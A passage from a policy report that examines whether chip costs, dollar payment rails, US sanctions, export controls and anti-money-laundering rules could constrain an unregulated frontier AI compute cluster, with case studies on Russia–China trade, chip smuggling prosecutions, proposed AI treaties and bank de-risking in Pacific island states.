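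Epoch AI puts the total cost at about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Moving abroad probably wouldn't lower the cost much. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* provisionally found similar total costs for a 100-megawatt site in the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

An ungoverned builder would pay more for capital than an American cloud company does. Take $30 billion of computing hardware, Epoch AI's figure for a gigawatt of server power. At a factor of 0.24 it costs $7.2 billion a year. The table shows how the cost changes with the life of the hardware and the required return:

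| Years of use | Factor at 7% | Yearly cost | Factor at 20% | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | $11.4 billion | 0.47 | $14.2 billion |
| 5 | 0.24 | $7.3 billion | 0.33 | $10.0 billion |
| 7 | 0.19 | $5.6 billion | 0.28 | $8.3 billion |

The 20% return is an illustrative figure for expensive capital, not a lender's quote. But under the break-even formula in the last section, a lender would need that return if governments had a 15% chance of cutting the cluster off each year. The life of the chips matters at least as much as the return. Shortening the chips' life from five years to three adds $4.1 billion at the lower return, while raising the return to 20% and keeping the five-year life adds $2.7 billion.

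A borrower has to pay these sums every year, but a builder who uses their own fortune owes them to nobody. For that builder, the factor measures what the money could have earned elsewhere. They pay for the cluster up front and then pay only running costs, about $0.7 billion a year in Epoch AI's model, until they buy new chips.

### How long chips last

People who disagree about whether chips last three years or six often mean different things by "last". A chip's life can end when it breaks, when it reaches the end of the depreciation period its owner's accountants chose, or when newer chips make it uncompetitive even though it still works.

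Breakage is the least important. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, attributes short chip lives to heat and electrical stress. The replacement records for GPUs, the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells, in Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) are evidence against this. At Delta, an American academic cluster, technicians replaced A100s at a rate of 0.36% a year and the newer H100s at 0.82%. The sample includes only six replacements, and the H100 records cover less than five months.

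The 9% yearly failure rate that critics often quote is based on interruptions during Meta's training of Llama 3, when GPU and memory faults stopped work on 16,384 H100s 220 times in 54 days. A restart fixes most memory errors without a new chip. Older Nvidia chips still worked when Google and Microsoft retired them from their clouds after seven to nine years.

The accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads a server's cost in its reports to investors. Alphabet and CoreWeave use about six years and Meta five to five and a half, according to the annual reports that Sean summarizes in *GPU Depreciation Explained* (2026). On January 1, 2025, Amazon shortened the life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was advancing faster, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year. On the same day, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers,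 which cut its depreciation by $2.9 billion. Both companies were buying similar equipment, so these figures reflect managers' judgment as much as the chips themselves.

Managers also have a reason to favor long depreciation periods, because they make profits look higher. The investor Michael Burry believes that cloud companies replace hardware every two or three years. On that basis, National Law Review reports, he estimated that their earnings for 2026–2028 could be overstated by more than $176 billion. Nvidia answers that customers depreciate chips over four to six years because that is how long they see them last. Rajgopal (2026) objects to both sides in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, pointing out that an old chip that still runs proves neither that the accounts are right nor that the investment earned enough.

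### What older chips still earn

Nvidia's main argument for long chip lifespans is that chips move to less demanding work when newer ones arrive. Mihir Kshirsagar disputes this in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, arguing that the old chips have too few buyers and that Nvidia releases new generations faster than those buyers can absorb them. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, so in a data center short of power, an old chip takes up capacity that a new one would use better. As evidence, Kshirsagar said in December 2025 that chip rents had fallen to little more than operating cost.

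| Date | H100, per hour | A100, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early price | Over $8 (summer 2023) | $4.10 (2020) |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | $1.35 |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | $1.02–1.58 |

The December figures are from Kshirsagar and the others are from Zeoli. The two use different price indexes, so small differences mean little. Zeoli's contract prices give a cleaner comparison. A one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although by Kshirsagar's argument it should have kept falling. Zeoli estimates the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, well below the lowest rent in the table. In August CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs until 2029, nine years after the chip came out.

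Resale prices would be a more direct test, but few chips are resold. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that loan agreements forbid CoreWeave and two other neoclouds to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Rajgopal calls the market for used AI chips thin and warns that a price taken during a shortage or a glut can mislead. Rents can mislead in the same way, since computing capacity was scarce for much of 2026 and a slump in AI spending could push rents down again.

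Current evidence suggests that AI chips have a commercial life of five or six years and earn most of their income early. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, a price that includes its share of the server and network. At market rents, it earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it earns about $12,000 in each of the next three years, half of its six-year income will have come in the first two.

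Durable chips weaken the case for controlling AI through finance, because they make a cluster cheaper per year and let its owner go longer between purchases. An owner outside regulation would struggle to rent out old chips but could keep using them. Rajgopal distinguishes a machine's value to its owner from the price a buyer would pay, and the two could differ greatly for a cluster that nobody may lawfully buy or rent.

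### How quickly a cluster falls behind

Colossus 1 in Memphis was the largest site in September 2024. Just 27 months later, at its original size, it would have about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a share only slightly higher than that of Huawei's Horinger. SpaceXAI has since enlarged Colossus 1, and Anthropic uses it, so it is still productive.

A doubling every seven months, the pace of the record for a single site, is growth of 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI got a range of 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold when it allowed for errors in the data. A cluster that matched the record on completion and never expanded would shrink relative to the largest site like this:

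| Years after completion | Growth of 2.3× a year | 3.3× | 5.1× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 3% | 1% |

In the near future, a frontier cluster should keep its rank for longer than the table indicates. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta Hyperion should then open within a few months of each other, each with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more. A copy of Colossus 2 finished today would keep its rank for most of a year and then drop to about 40% of the largest site's capacity.

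Matching the largest site is a strict standard, however, because companies divide big sites among many jobs. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* shows that the largest training run in Epoch AI's model database up to August 2026 drew a little over 100 megawatts. Labs disclose little about their newest models, so larger runs may exist. If that figure is about right, a gigawatt cluster has roughly ten times the power of the largest run. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that each year training power has doubled and hardware efficiency has improved by about 40%, so the computing used in the largest runs grows about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold lead lasts a little over two years.

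One generation of hardware therefore lets its owner match the largest sites for about a year and the largest training runs for perhaps two. To keep up for longer, the owner must buy again on a larger scale. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Matching it would cost about $86 billion at today's $38 billion per gigawatt, and more with newer chips.

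Longer-term data support this. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs, counting only each run's share of the hardware, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI separately found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. If that trend continued, the largest one in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Premise 1 is much stronger for an owner who means to keep up than for one who means to build once.

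### Why buying again is risky

An ungoverned owner who orders new chips has to deal again with the few companies that make them and the governments that control their exports. Since the last order, those governments may have learned who the owner is, which companies handled the shipment and where the chips went, and they can change the rules before the next order.

Suppose, for illustration, that governments have a one-in-five chance of stopping any given order. If the orders are independent, a single order gets through 80% of the time, three in a row 51%, and five in a row 33%. The odds would be better for an owner who had found a dependable supplier and worse for one whose supplier had just been imprisoned.

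Governments could also do damage by delaying a chip order, for example by holding it in customs, because chips earn so much of their income early. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, over 5% of its value. At the same rate, a one-gigawatt data center would lose more than $5 billion.

Restricting spare parts gives less control than restricting new chips. If H100s fail at the rate seen at Delta, an owner would need to replace about 2.5% of them over three years. For $30 billion of hardware, that means buying roughly $750 million of spares at the outset, plus somewhat more for pumps, power supplies and network equipment. Software support also lasts a long time. Nvidia supported one generation of chips in new versions of its programming software for eight years, and software already installed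 keeps working after support ends.

Skilled staff would be harder to stockpile. At the rate in Meta's records, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 47 unplanned interruptions a day from all causes. Staff would have to diagnose them, and most people who know how are citizens of countries with an interest in the cluster. Under the nationality principle, their governments could forbid them to work there.

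### Whether one purchase is enough

The yearly cost of replacing chips would not be a problem for a builder who wanted only one training run, because such runs usually take months, far less than the life of the chips. The builder would buy all the hardware, including spares, at the start. The finished model is a set of files that the builder could copy to other countries, so a government that seized the cluster a year later would not necessarily recover the model. Running the model for a modest number of users takes far fewer chips than training it, and older chips would be adequate.

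Before a single large run, developers do many smaller experiments. Some large runs fail, and even a successful one usually produces a model that needs further training before it is useful. The same cluster can do all this work within its first two years, so the builder needs more time and staff but doesn't have to buy more chips.

Rivals would also overtake the model within a year or two. That would seriously hurt a company that wants customers or a data haven that hopes to keep attracting developers. It matters much less to someone who wants one particular capability, such as a tool for cyberattacks. It also does little to help regulators, because if the rules apply to every training run above a fixed amount of computing, a cluster could still do a forbidden run three years later, even if larger clusters had opened elsewhere.

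The better reply is that even a single purchase takes many months to deliver. Anthropic's lenders expected its chips to arrive in about 16 stages over more than a year, and Epoch AI notes that even the fastest large sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation. A government that found out during that time could still stop the later shipments and leave the owner with a fraction of a cluster. After the last delivery, the cost of future chips would not constrain an owner who did not want any.

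## How dollar payments and secondary sanctions reach hardware purchases abroad

A cluster that arrives in 16 deliveries needs many large payments, and the suppliers of the best AI chips generally want dollars. A dollar payment between two foreign companies almost always passes through a bank in New York. The US government can therefore block some purchases between foreign companies. It can also threaten to cut foreign banks off from the banks in New York. Premise 3, that financial institutions will refuse an ungoverned cluster or that their governments can make them refuse, depends largely on these two powers.

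### One payment for a shipment of servers

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys $300 million of servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan. The payment would normally go like this:

1. The buyer tells its Malaysian bank to pay. The bank keeps its dollars at a correspondent bank in New York, which holds accounts and makes payments for foreign banks.
2. The Malaysian bank sends the correspondent an instruction, usually over SWIFT, a Belgian network that carries messages between banks but no money.
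3. Software at the correspondent compares the names in the instruction with the government's sanctions lists. If a name matches, staff hold the payment and investigate. If the match is real, they must freeze the money or reject the payment, depending on the sanctions.
4. If nothing matches, the correspondent sends the money to the Taiwanese bank's own correspondent. It uses either CHIPS, a clearing system that large banks own, or Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. (If both foreign banks use the same correspondent, it just moves the money from one account to the other.)
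5. The second correspondent checks the names again and credits the Taiwanese bank, which pays the manufacturer.

American law applies from step 3, when a bank in New York handles the payment. According to FREE Policy Briefs, nearly every dollar payment goes through an American correspondent bank, including payments between two Asian or African banks.

The correspondent bank sees names, account numbers, an amount and perhaps an invoice reference, but not the servers or their destination. Its screening software therefore works well against a buyer the government has already named but badly against others, and it finds nothing if the buyer is a new company that no government has heard of.

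### Whom the sanctions bind

Most American sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It allows the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and then to freeze property and forbid transactions. An executive order sets out the grounds, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) picks the targets. Under these blocking sanctions, Americans must freeze any of the target's property they hold and may not deal with the target anywhere in the world.

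OFAC extends blocking sanctions to companies through its 50% rule, issued in its present form in 2014. If blocked people together own at least half of a company, directly or through other companies, it is also blocked, even if its name is on no list. Two listed investors with 25% each are enough. A special purpose vehicle set up to own a cluster would be blocked if a listed developer held half its shares. But a bank in New York can apply the rule only if it knows who the shareholders are.

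The Malaysian buyer is not American, so the ban on dealing with a listed party does not bind it directly. But since 2007 the same act has made it illegal to "cause" a violation, for example by getting a New York bank to process a payment it would have had to refuse. The Singaporean company CSE Global and a subsidiary paid $12 million to settle such a case in 2017. The subsidiary had made 104 dollar payments, worth about $11 million, to suppliers for energy projects in Iran. Neither company was American, and the payments started at a bank in Singapore.

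If the buyer pays in another currency and no American is involved, none of this applies. Secondary sanctions are meant for such cases. Kenyon explains in *Secondary Sanctions* that the United States can't tell foreigners what to do at home in their own currency, but it can forbid Americans to deal with them. A foreign bank then chooses between keeping the sanctioned customer and keeping its dollar business.

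Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed on December 22, 2023, amended a 2021 order on Russia, Executive Order 14024, to apply this threat to banks that served Russia's war economy. According to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024), it covers foreign banks that carry out significant transactions for certain listed parties, "knowingly or unknowingly", so a bank can be sanctioned even if it never asked what its customer was buying. OFAC may close or restrict such a bank's correspondent accounts in the United States, or block the bank entirely.

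The threat of secondary sanctions deters banks that have valuable dollar business to lose. A bank can expect to profit from a customer only if the fee it earns exceeds the chance that the US government punishes it multiplied by what it would lose. A fee of 0.1% on the $50 billion price of a cluster is $50 million. If losing its dollar business would cost the bank $10 billion, it should refuse when the chance of punishment is above 0.5%. Raising the fee to 1% only raises that limit to 5%. A bank with no dollar business has little to lose and might accept even if it expected to be caught.

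### How banks have responded

The case of the French bank BNP Paribas is the standard warning. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers*, the bank admitted moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients between 2004 and 2012. It pleaded guilty in 2014, forfeited $8.83 billion and paid a $140 million fine, a total slightly above the sum it had moved. New York's financial regulator also barred the business lines responsible from clearing dollars for a year, and 13 employees, including the group's chief operating officer, had to leave. BNP Paribas was the first bank to be convicted and sentenced for breaking American sanctions.

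BNP Paribas later helped arrange the loan for Anthropic's chips. A bank with that history would probably readily refuse to deal with a sanctioned cluster. But the illegal payments had gone on for eight years before the guilty plea, and the Justice Department found that some continued for nearly two years after the bank began investigating itself. A builder who needs payments to clear for only a year or two could finish before anyone punishes the bank.

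The December 2023 order is a better test of whether a threat can stop payments in advance, because foreign banks had to react before OFAC had punished anyone under it. On the day President Biden signed it, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that anyone supporting Russia's war effort risked losing access to the American financial system, as Tandon (2023), in *U.S. Starts Targeting Banks That Help Russian War in Ukraine*, reported. Major Chinese banks soon began to restrict payments from Russia. An anonymous source quoted by The Moscow Times (2024) said that about 80% of payments to China were coming back in late March. Chinese exports to Russia fell, but not for long:

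| Period | Chinese exports to Russia, compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | −16% |
| First half of 2024 | About −1% |
| August 2024 | +10% |
| January–October 2025 | −11.9% |

The first two figures come from *Export Controls and Technology Transfer*, the economist Ribakova's 2025 testimony to a congressional commission. The August figure comes from *Russia's weak spot*, by Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński, and the last comes from *China–Russia Trade Falls Nearly 9% in 2025 Amid Sanctions Pressure*, by Kulakova.

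China's exports to Russia fell sharply for about two months in 2024 and then recovered. The longer decline in 2025 probably had several causes, one being that Russia had since raised its taxes on imported cars, which made up more than a fifth of those exports in 2024.

Trade totals also don't show the harm the payment problems caused. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński found that payments took longer, deliveries slowed and importers paid more, and that small and medium-sized Russian companies suffered most. By September 2024 the Bank of China had cut the net assets of its Russian branch by about 40%. The problems have persisted, and in June 2026 a senior executive at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, complained that intermediary banks often rejected payments without a detailed explanation (Ma, 2026, *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*).

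The Moscow Times' *Delays and Rising Costs Hamper Russia-China Trade in August* (2024) relayed a Reuters report that Chinese state banks had halted Russian transactions "en masse". Banking sources said payments in "priority areas" still worked, because both governments wanted that trade to continue, and oil and grain exporters reported no trouble getting paid. If Beijing wanted a frontier cluster built outside regulation, it would presumably treat payments for the chips as a priority too. A private developer with no government behind it would face the same payment problems as small importers.

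### What the threat cannot reach

Paying in yuan takes a payment out of American jurisdiction, but it doesn't protect the bank that handles it from US sanctions. Reportedly about 90% of Russia's trade with China is now in yuan or rubles, so most of these payments don't pass through a New York bank. Chinese banks delayed and returned payments anyway because they feared losing their dollar accounts, which they need for other customers.

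China's yuan payment network, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, could easily handle the sums involved. It processes more than $100 billion a day, according to *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, a 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The full price of a frontier cluster would be about half a day's traffic. A builder needs a bank willing to send the payment and a supplier willing to take yuan, and a Chinese supplier is much more likely to do so.

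A bank with almost no dollar business may be willing to handle payments that risk secondary sanctions. The Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, kept handling Iranian payments after the United States threatened such sanctions in late 2011, and the United States sanctioned it in 2012. Koning (2024) suggests that China might "serve up a sacrificial bank or two" in the same way to keep its trade with Russia going. Something like this has happened. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) names second- and third-tier Chinese companies, particularly banks, as the main beneficiaries of Russia's turn to the east. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025) describes regional banks processing payments for sanctioned oil.

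Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński doubt that small border banks have the staff and systems to replace the large ones. That limits the trade of a whole country, which has thousands of importers. It would matter less for a cluster, whose owner might make only a few dozen payments, although intelligence agencies could also notice payments that large more easily. The small bank would only have to pass on the owner's money. If the owner needed to borrow $50 billion, no border bank could lend it.

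Governments can also forbid their companies to obey foreign sanctions. The European Union passed such a law, its Blocking Statute, in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba. It forbids European companies to comply with the American measures it lists and lets them sue for damage those measures cause them.

The statute did little to protect trade with Iran after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal and reimposed its sanctions. European companies gave up their Iranian business rather than risk their access to dollars, according to the Kyiv School of Economics (2025). In 2019 France, Germany and Britain created INSTEX, a channel for lawful trade with Iran without dollars. CSIS reports that it processed only a handful of transactions before it closed in 2023.

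Retaliation is a more serious obstacle, at least when the sanctioned bank is Chinese. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned two small Chinese banks near the Russian border, and China responded the next month by banning dealings with two Lithuanian banks. A large American bank would have much more to lose in China than a Lithuanian one.

Sanctions on a major Chinese bank would also hurt the United States directly. Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia?* explains that many American companies could not pay Chinese factories or collect money for their own exports. Edward Fishman, a former Treasury official quoted there, says that many companies have defied threats of secondary sanctions, but asks whether Washington really wants to strain its relations with China or the United Arab Emirates. CEPA, another Washington think tank, says that new American sanctions listings against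 Russia have slowed to an "inconsistent trickle". If banks expect such restraint, they will estimate *q* as close to zero, and the threat will stop deterring large banks as well.

The threat of US sanctions drove a private contractor off the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, but it only delayed Russia, which had its own ships. In December 2019, with the pipe between Russia and Germany nearly complete, Congress authorized sanctions on the ships laying it. The contractor, the Swiss-based company Allseas, stopped work within days. Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, finished the pipe with Russian ships in September 2021. A similar delay of 21 months would still leave a cluster far behind, because at the recent pace the largest AI site would grow eightfold in that time.

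### Export controls follow the chips

Unlike sanctions, export controls apply to goods, regardless of who pays for them or in what currency. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology or software, including chips that Nvidia designs and a Taiwanese company manufactures. A buyer who paid for such chips in yuan through the Bank of Kunlun would still need any license the rules require. But the rules have centered on China and a list of other destinations, so a small permissive state might be free to import chips until the United States adds it to the list.

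Russia's experience suggests that neither instrument is enough when many companies make the goods. The United States and its allies keep a list of 50 types of electronics and machinery that Russia needs most for its weapons. Ribakova found that Russia imported $12.5 billion of these goods in 2023. Chinese companies had made just under half of them in China, where Western governments have the least power to intervene. CSIS found that Russia's imports of sensitive goods had largely recovered within a year of the 2022 invasion, though Russia paid more and lost access to better Western products. The United States imposed more than 6,000 sanctions under its main Russia order, but CSIS judged that each round of secondary sanctions moved the trade elsewhere rather than stopping it.

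A frontier cluster would be harder to supply this way. Its computing hardware alone would cost more than twice as much as a year of those Russian imports, and only a few companies make suitable chips. Chinese suppliers could fill part of the gap, but the small size of Huawei's Horinger site suggests they are still far from filling all of it.

Recent prosecutions show how much hardware has evaded export controls. In October 2025 a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling after they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to an American server maker, alleging that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that many of them went on to China.

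Even the larger sum is only 5% of the price of a frontier cluster. But in both cases, large payments cleared and hardware shipped before anyone was charged, which is evidence against the idea that banks will notice such purchases. The payment records were more useful afterwards, as evidence for prosecutors. In a Florida case from November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with illegally exporting Nvidia chips and added money-laundering counts over nearly $3.9 million in transfers from China. American law makes it a separate crime to send money into the United States to promote smuggling, so the sender can be prosecuted even if no one involved is on a sanctions list.

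Banks can be liable as well. The export rules forbid anyone to finance or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. In guidance published in October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security told banks to check customers against its lists of restricted companies, look for warning signs such as a customer who won't say who will use the goods, and screen cross-border payments in real time against some of the lists. The bureau cannot expect a correspondent bank in New York to inspect a shipment, and a bank with no reason for suspicion does not break the rule. The buyer's bank and any lender know far more about the purchase, so the guidance puts most pressure on them.

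### Whether a government could sanction a developer for breaking AI rules

No current American sanctions program appears to treat training an AI model without permission as grounds for blocking someone. A developer could still be sanctioned for other reasons. For instance, a 2015 executive order covers serious cyberattacks from abroad, so OFAC could probably use it against a company whose model broke into American hospitals' computer systems. The order would be a poor fit for a company that had only failed to get a license.

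In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, a Chinese AI developer, because it linked the company's facial-recognition software to the surveillance of Uyghurs. SenseTime postponed a planned share sale in Hong Kong but completed it before the end of the month, raising about $740 million. Chinese state-backed funds were among the main buyers. The ban was much weaker than blocking sanctions and the sum was small, but the outcome supports the earlier point that a developer with Beijing's approval can find money elsewhere.

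Another Treasury rule comes closer to sanctioning AI development itself. Since January 2025 it has barred Americans from many kinds of investment in Chinese companies that train AI models with more than 10^25 computing operations. The rule shows that a government can write a computing threshold into financial law. But it was designed for China and binds American investors rather than foreign banks, so it would not stop a Swiss bank from lending to a Brazilian developer in a small permissive state.

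The president could fill the gap quickly. If an unlicensed cluster abroad threatened national security, the president could declare a new emergency under the 1977 act and issue a new order, with most of the text copied from earlier orders. On May 1, 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14404 on Cuba, which CSIS describes as a clause-by-clause match for the 2021 Russia order. It includes the 2023 threat to foreign banks. Within months, the government had sanctioned 55 people and entities under it.

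An order on AI would have to define the forbidden conduct, such as operating an unlicensed cluster above a certain size. The government would also have to learn who owned a cluster before it could list them as targets, and other countries would have to accept the rule as a safety measure. All the large Western economies supported the campaign against Russia, but CSIS finds that fewer than 1% of the American listings on Cuba also appear on European Union or British lists. If the United States alone required a license and then sanctioned foreign developers who lacked one, many governments would suspect it of protecting its own AI companies.

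The government would hardly need sanctions against a domestic developer. The 1977 act concerns threats from abroad, and American regulators could fine a company at home or ask a court to stop it.

### Sanctions in proposed AI agreements

An international agreement could solve the problem of support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal and includes a full treaty text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Members would also restrict sales of chips and chipmaking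 equipment to countries outside the agreement.

Under Article XI, the Executive Council may "call for sanctions", among other steps, if it finds a member in violation. Article XII allows members to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere by sabotage, seizure or military attack, but except in emergencies, they should first try other measures, including economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. Scher and colleagues also expect sanctions to help persuade reluctant countries to join.

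China's membership would matter more than any wording on sanctions. The main gap in the American system is that Beijing can let Chinese banks, large or small, serve customers whom Washington wants to isolate. If China enforced the same AI rules, a bank like Kunlun would have to answer to its own supervisor for doing so. The owner of an ungoverned cluster would then have trouble paying in either dollars or yuan and buying either Nvidia or Huawei chips.

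The draft gives little detail on how the sanctions would work and leaves unclear whether they would cover foreign banks. If the Council called for sanctions, each member would still have to act under its own law before any accounts were frozen. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so either could presumably protect a project of its own. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a Council of 15 countries that would decide most matters by majority vote. That would make it easier to reach a finding against the United States or China, but that country might also be more likely to ignore it.

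Scher and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite United Nations sanctions, because its government was willing to accept years of isolation to have them. A state that expected a similar advantage from advanced AI might make the same choice, so the draft keeps the use of force in reserve.

Sanctions also usually take years to wear a target down, while a training run takes months. They would be most useful during construction, when the owner still has to pay for chips and reassure lenders. Once a prohibited run was under way, members would probably treat it as one of the emergencies in which Article XII lets them skip sanctions.

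The low limit on unmonitored chips is hard to enforce through financial checks. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and no bank would question a payment of that size. Financial checks might reveal a frontier cluster, but the agreement would need inspectors and chip tracking to find small ones.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending banks' customer checks to cloud computing. Cloud companies would have to identify anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing, ask what it is for, and check the customer's name against OFAC and United Nations sanctions lists. Governments could coordinate sanctions against companies that moved controlled chipmaking equipment without declaring it. The paper's precedent for the penalties is the $1.3 billion that the Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024 for failing to vet its customers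 properly.

These checks would make it harder for a sanctioned developer to rent a frontier cluster. They would do less about a developer who owned one, since that developer would be its own customer. Existing sanctions lists would also catch few people for breaking AI rules until some government made that a ground for listing. The proposal's separate plan to register each advanced chip and track every change of owner would be more useful against a private cluster, because banks and regulators could then connect an unfamiliar company's payment with the chips it was buying.

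## Anti-money-laundering rules and the loss of banks in small island states

Sanctions stop payments only for parties that a government has already named, whereas anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify every customer before moving any money. These rules also make small, remote countries expensive to serve, and foreign banks have been leaving such countries for more than a decade. A data haven on a small island might therefore look hard to finance, because banks would ask its owner difficult questions and its host country might not have a bank.

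### What a bank has to find out

Suppose a new company asks a bank in London for an account to pay for a $50 billion data center. The bank has to establish four things:

1. Who the customer is. Staff check the company's registration and directors and compare the names with sanctions lists.
2. Who really owns it. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, however many other companies stand in between. Many countries make banks identify anyone who holds about a quarter of the shares, a lower bar than the 50% in OFAC's rule.
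3. Where the money came from, such as a sale of shares, with documents to prove it.
4. What the account is for, including the likely size and destination of payments, so that staff can later recognize an unusual one.

Banks must report suspicious payments to the national financial intelligence unit, the government office that collects these reports. They also examine riskier customers more closely, a process known as enhanced due diligence, and would do so for a company with no history and $50 billion to spend.

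Most of this work falls on the bank that holds the customer's account. A correspondent bank in New York has to judge whether a foreign bank's controls are sound. But international standards don't require it to check that bank's customers, as the Pacific Islands Forum's *The Decline of Correspondent Banking in Pacific Island Countries* (2023) explains.

Anti-money-laundering checks are meant to find criminal money, and income from selling software is legal. If a government made unlicensed AI training a crime, its banks would have to treat income from such training within the country as criminal. But international standards require a country to treat income from foreign conduct as criminal only if the conduct is also a crime where it happened, and unlicensed training would be legal in a data haven. Countries may drop that condition, and would need to do so to use their banks against data havens.

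### The Task Force's lists

The standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that also publishes two lists of countries with weak controls. Its black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. According to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, the FIN-FSA, FATF asks governments only for enhanced due diligence on Myanmar. For North Korea, it tells them to end correspondent relationships with the country's banks, close those banks' foreign branches and limit business with North Koreans. Even so, FATF complained in October 2026 that North Korea had become better connected to the international financial system.

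The grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix their problems under closer supervision. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) does not call for enhanced checks on them and says its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. The list fell from 22 countries and territories in June to 18 in October, when FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. In a notice carried in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), the US Treasury asks American banks only to consider the lists when they review their own policies.

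Banks may still react more strongly than FATF asks. Rice, von Peter and Boar, whose 2020 analysis the Pacific Islands Forum cites, found that countries with a longer record of weak controls lost more correspondent banks than average. That doesn't prove that the lists caused the losses, since corruption and slow growth also drove banks away. Some grey-listed countries also still attract a lot of foreign business, such as Vietnam, where foreign electronics companies run very large factories.

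A FATF listing would also be poorly suited to use against a data haven. FATF judges a country's financial controls, so a country with sound controls could stay off both lists without having any AI law. FATF could widen its standards, as it did to cover the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But that part of the standards relies on UN Security Council sanctions, and China, Russia or the United States could veto an equivalent for AI.

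### Why banks leave small countries

De-risking is a bank's closing of accounts for a whole class of customers or countries because checking them costs more than they earn. A correspondent bank makes money from a small country's banks only if

*fV* > *C* + *qL*,

where *V* is the value of the payments it handles in a year, *f* its fee as a share of that value, *C* the yearly cost of the checks, *q* the chance of a penalty and *L* the size of the penalty. The cost *C* hardly depends on how much money passes through. If the checks cost $1 million a year and the fee is 0.1%, both illustrative figures, the bank needs $1 billion of payments a year before it earns anything, even with no risk of a fine. Many island states don't have that much business to offer.

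The World Bank's *Safeguarding financial lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) puts more weight on *C* than on *qL*. It found that banks left the Pacific mainly because its countries were too small to be profitable, and less because of poor compliance or perceived risk. The two causes are hard to separate, because stricter enforcement made the checks expensive. Crime itself seems to matter less. Of the 20 countries with the lowest scores on a 2021 index of organized crime, 11 were island states.

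Pacific countries lost about 60% of their active correspondents between 2011 and 2022, compared with about 30% worldwide, according to *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023), an article from Australia's central bank. Services in dollars and euros suffered most. The country figures, which the Pacific Islands Forum took from SWIFT data, also show how the value of payments changed:

| Country | Correspondents, 2011–2022 | Value of payments, 2011–2022 |
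|---|---|---|
| Cook Islands | −71% | −87% |
| Fiji | −66% | +61% |
| Vanuatu | −65% | +14% |
| Solomon Islands | −57% | +641% |
| Samoa | −52% | +278% |
| Tonga | −49% | −33% |
| Kiribati | −41% | +13,298% |

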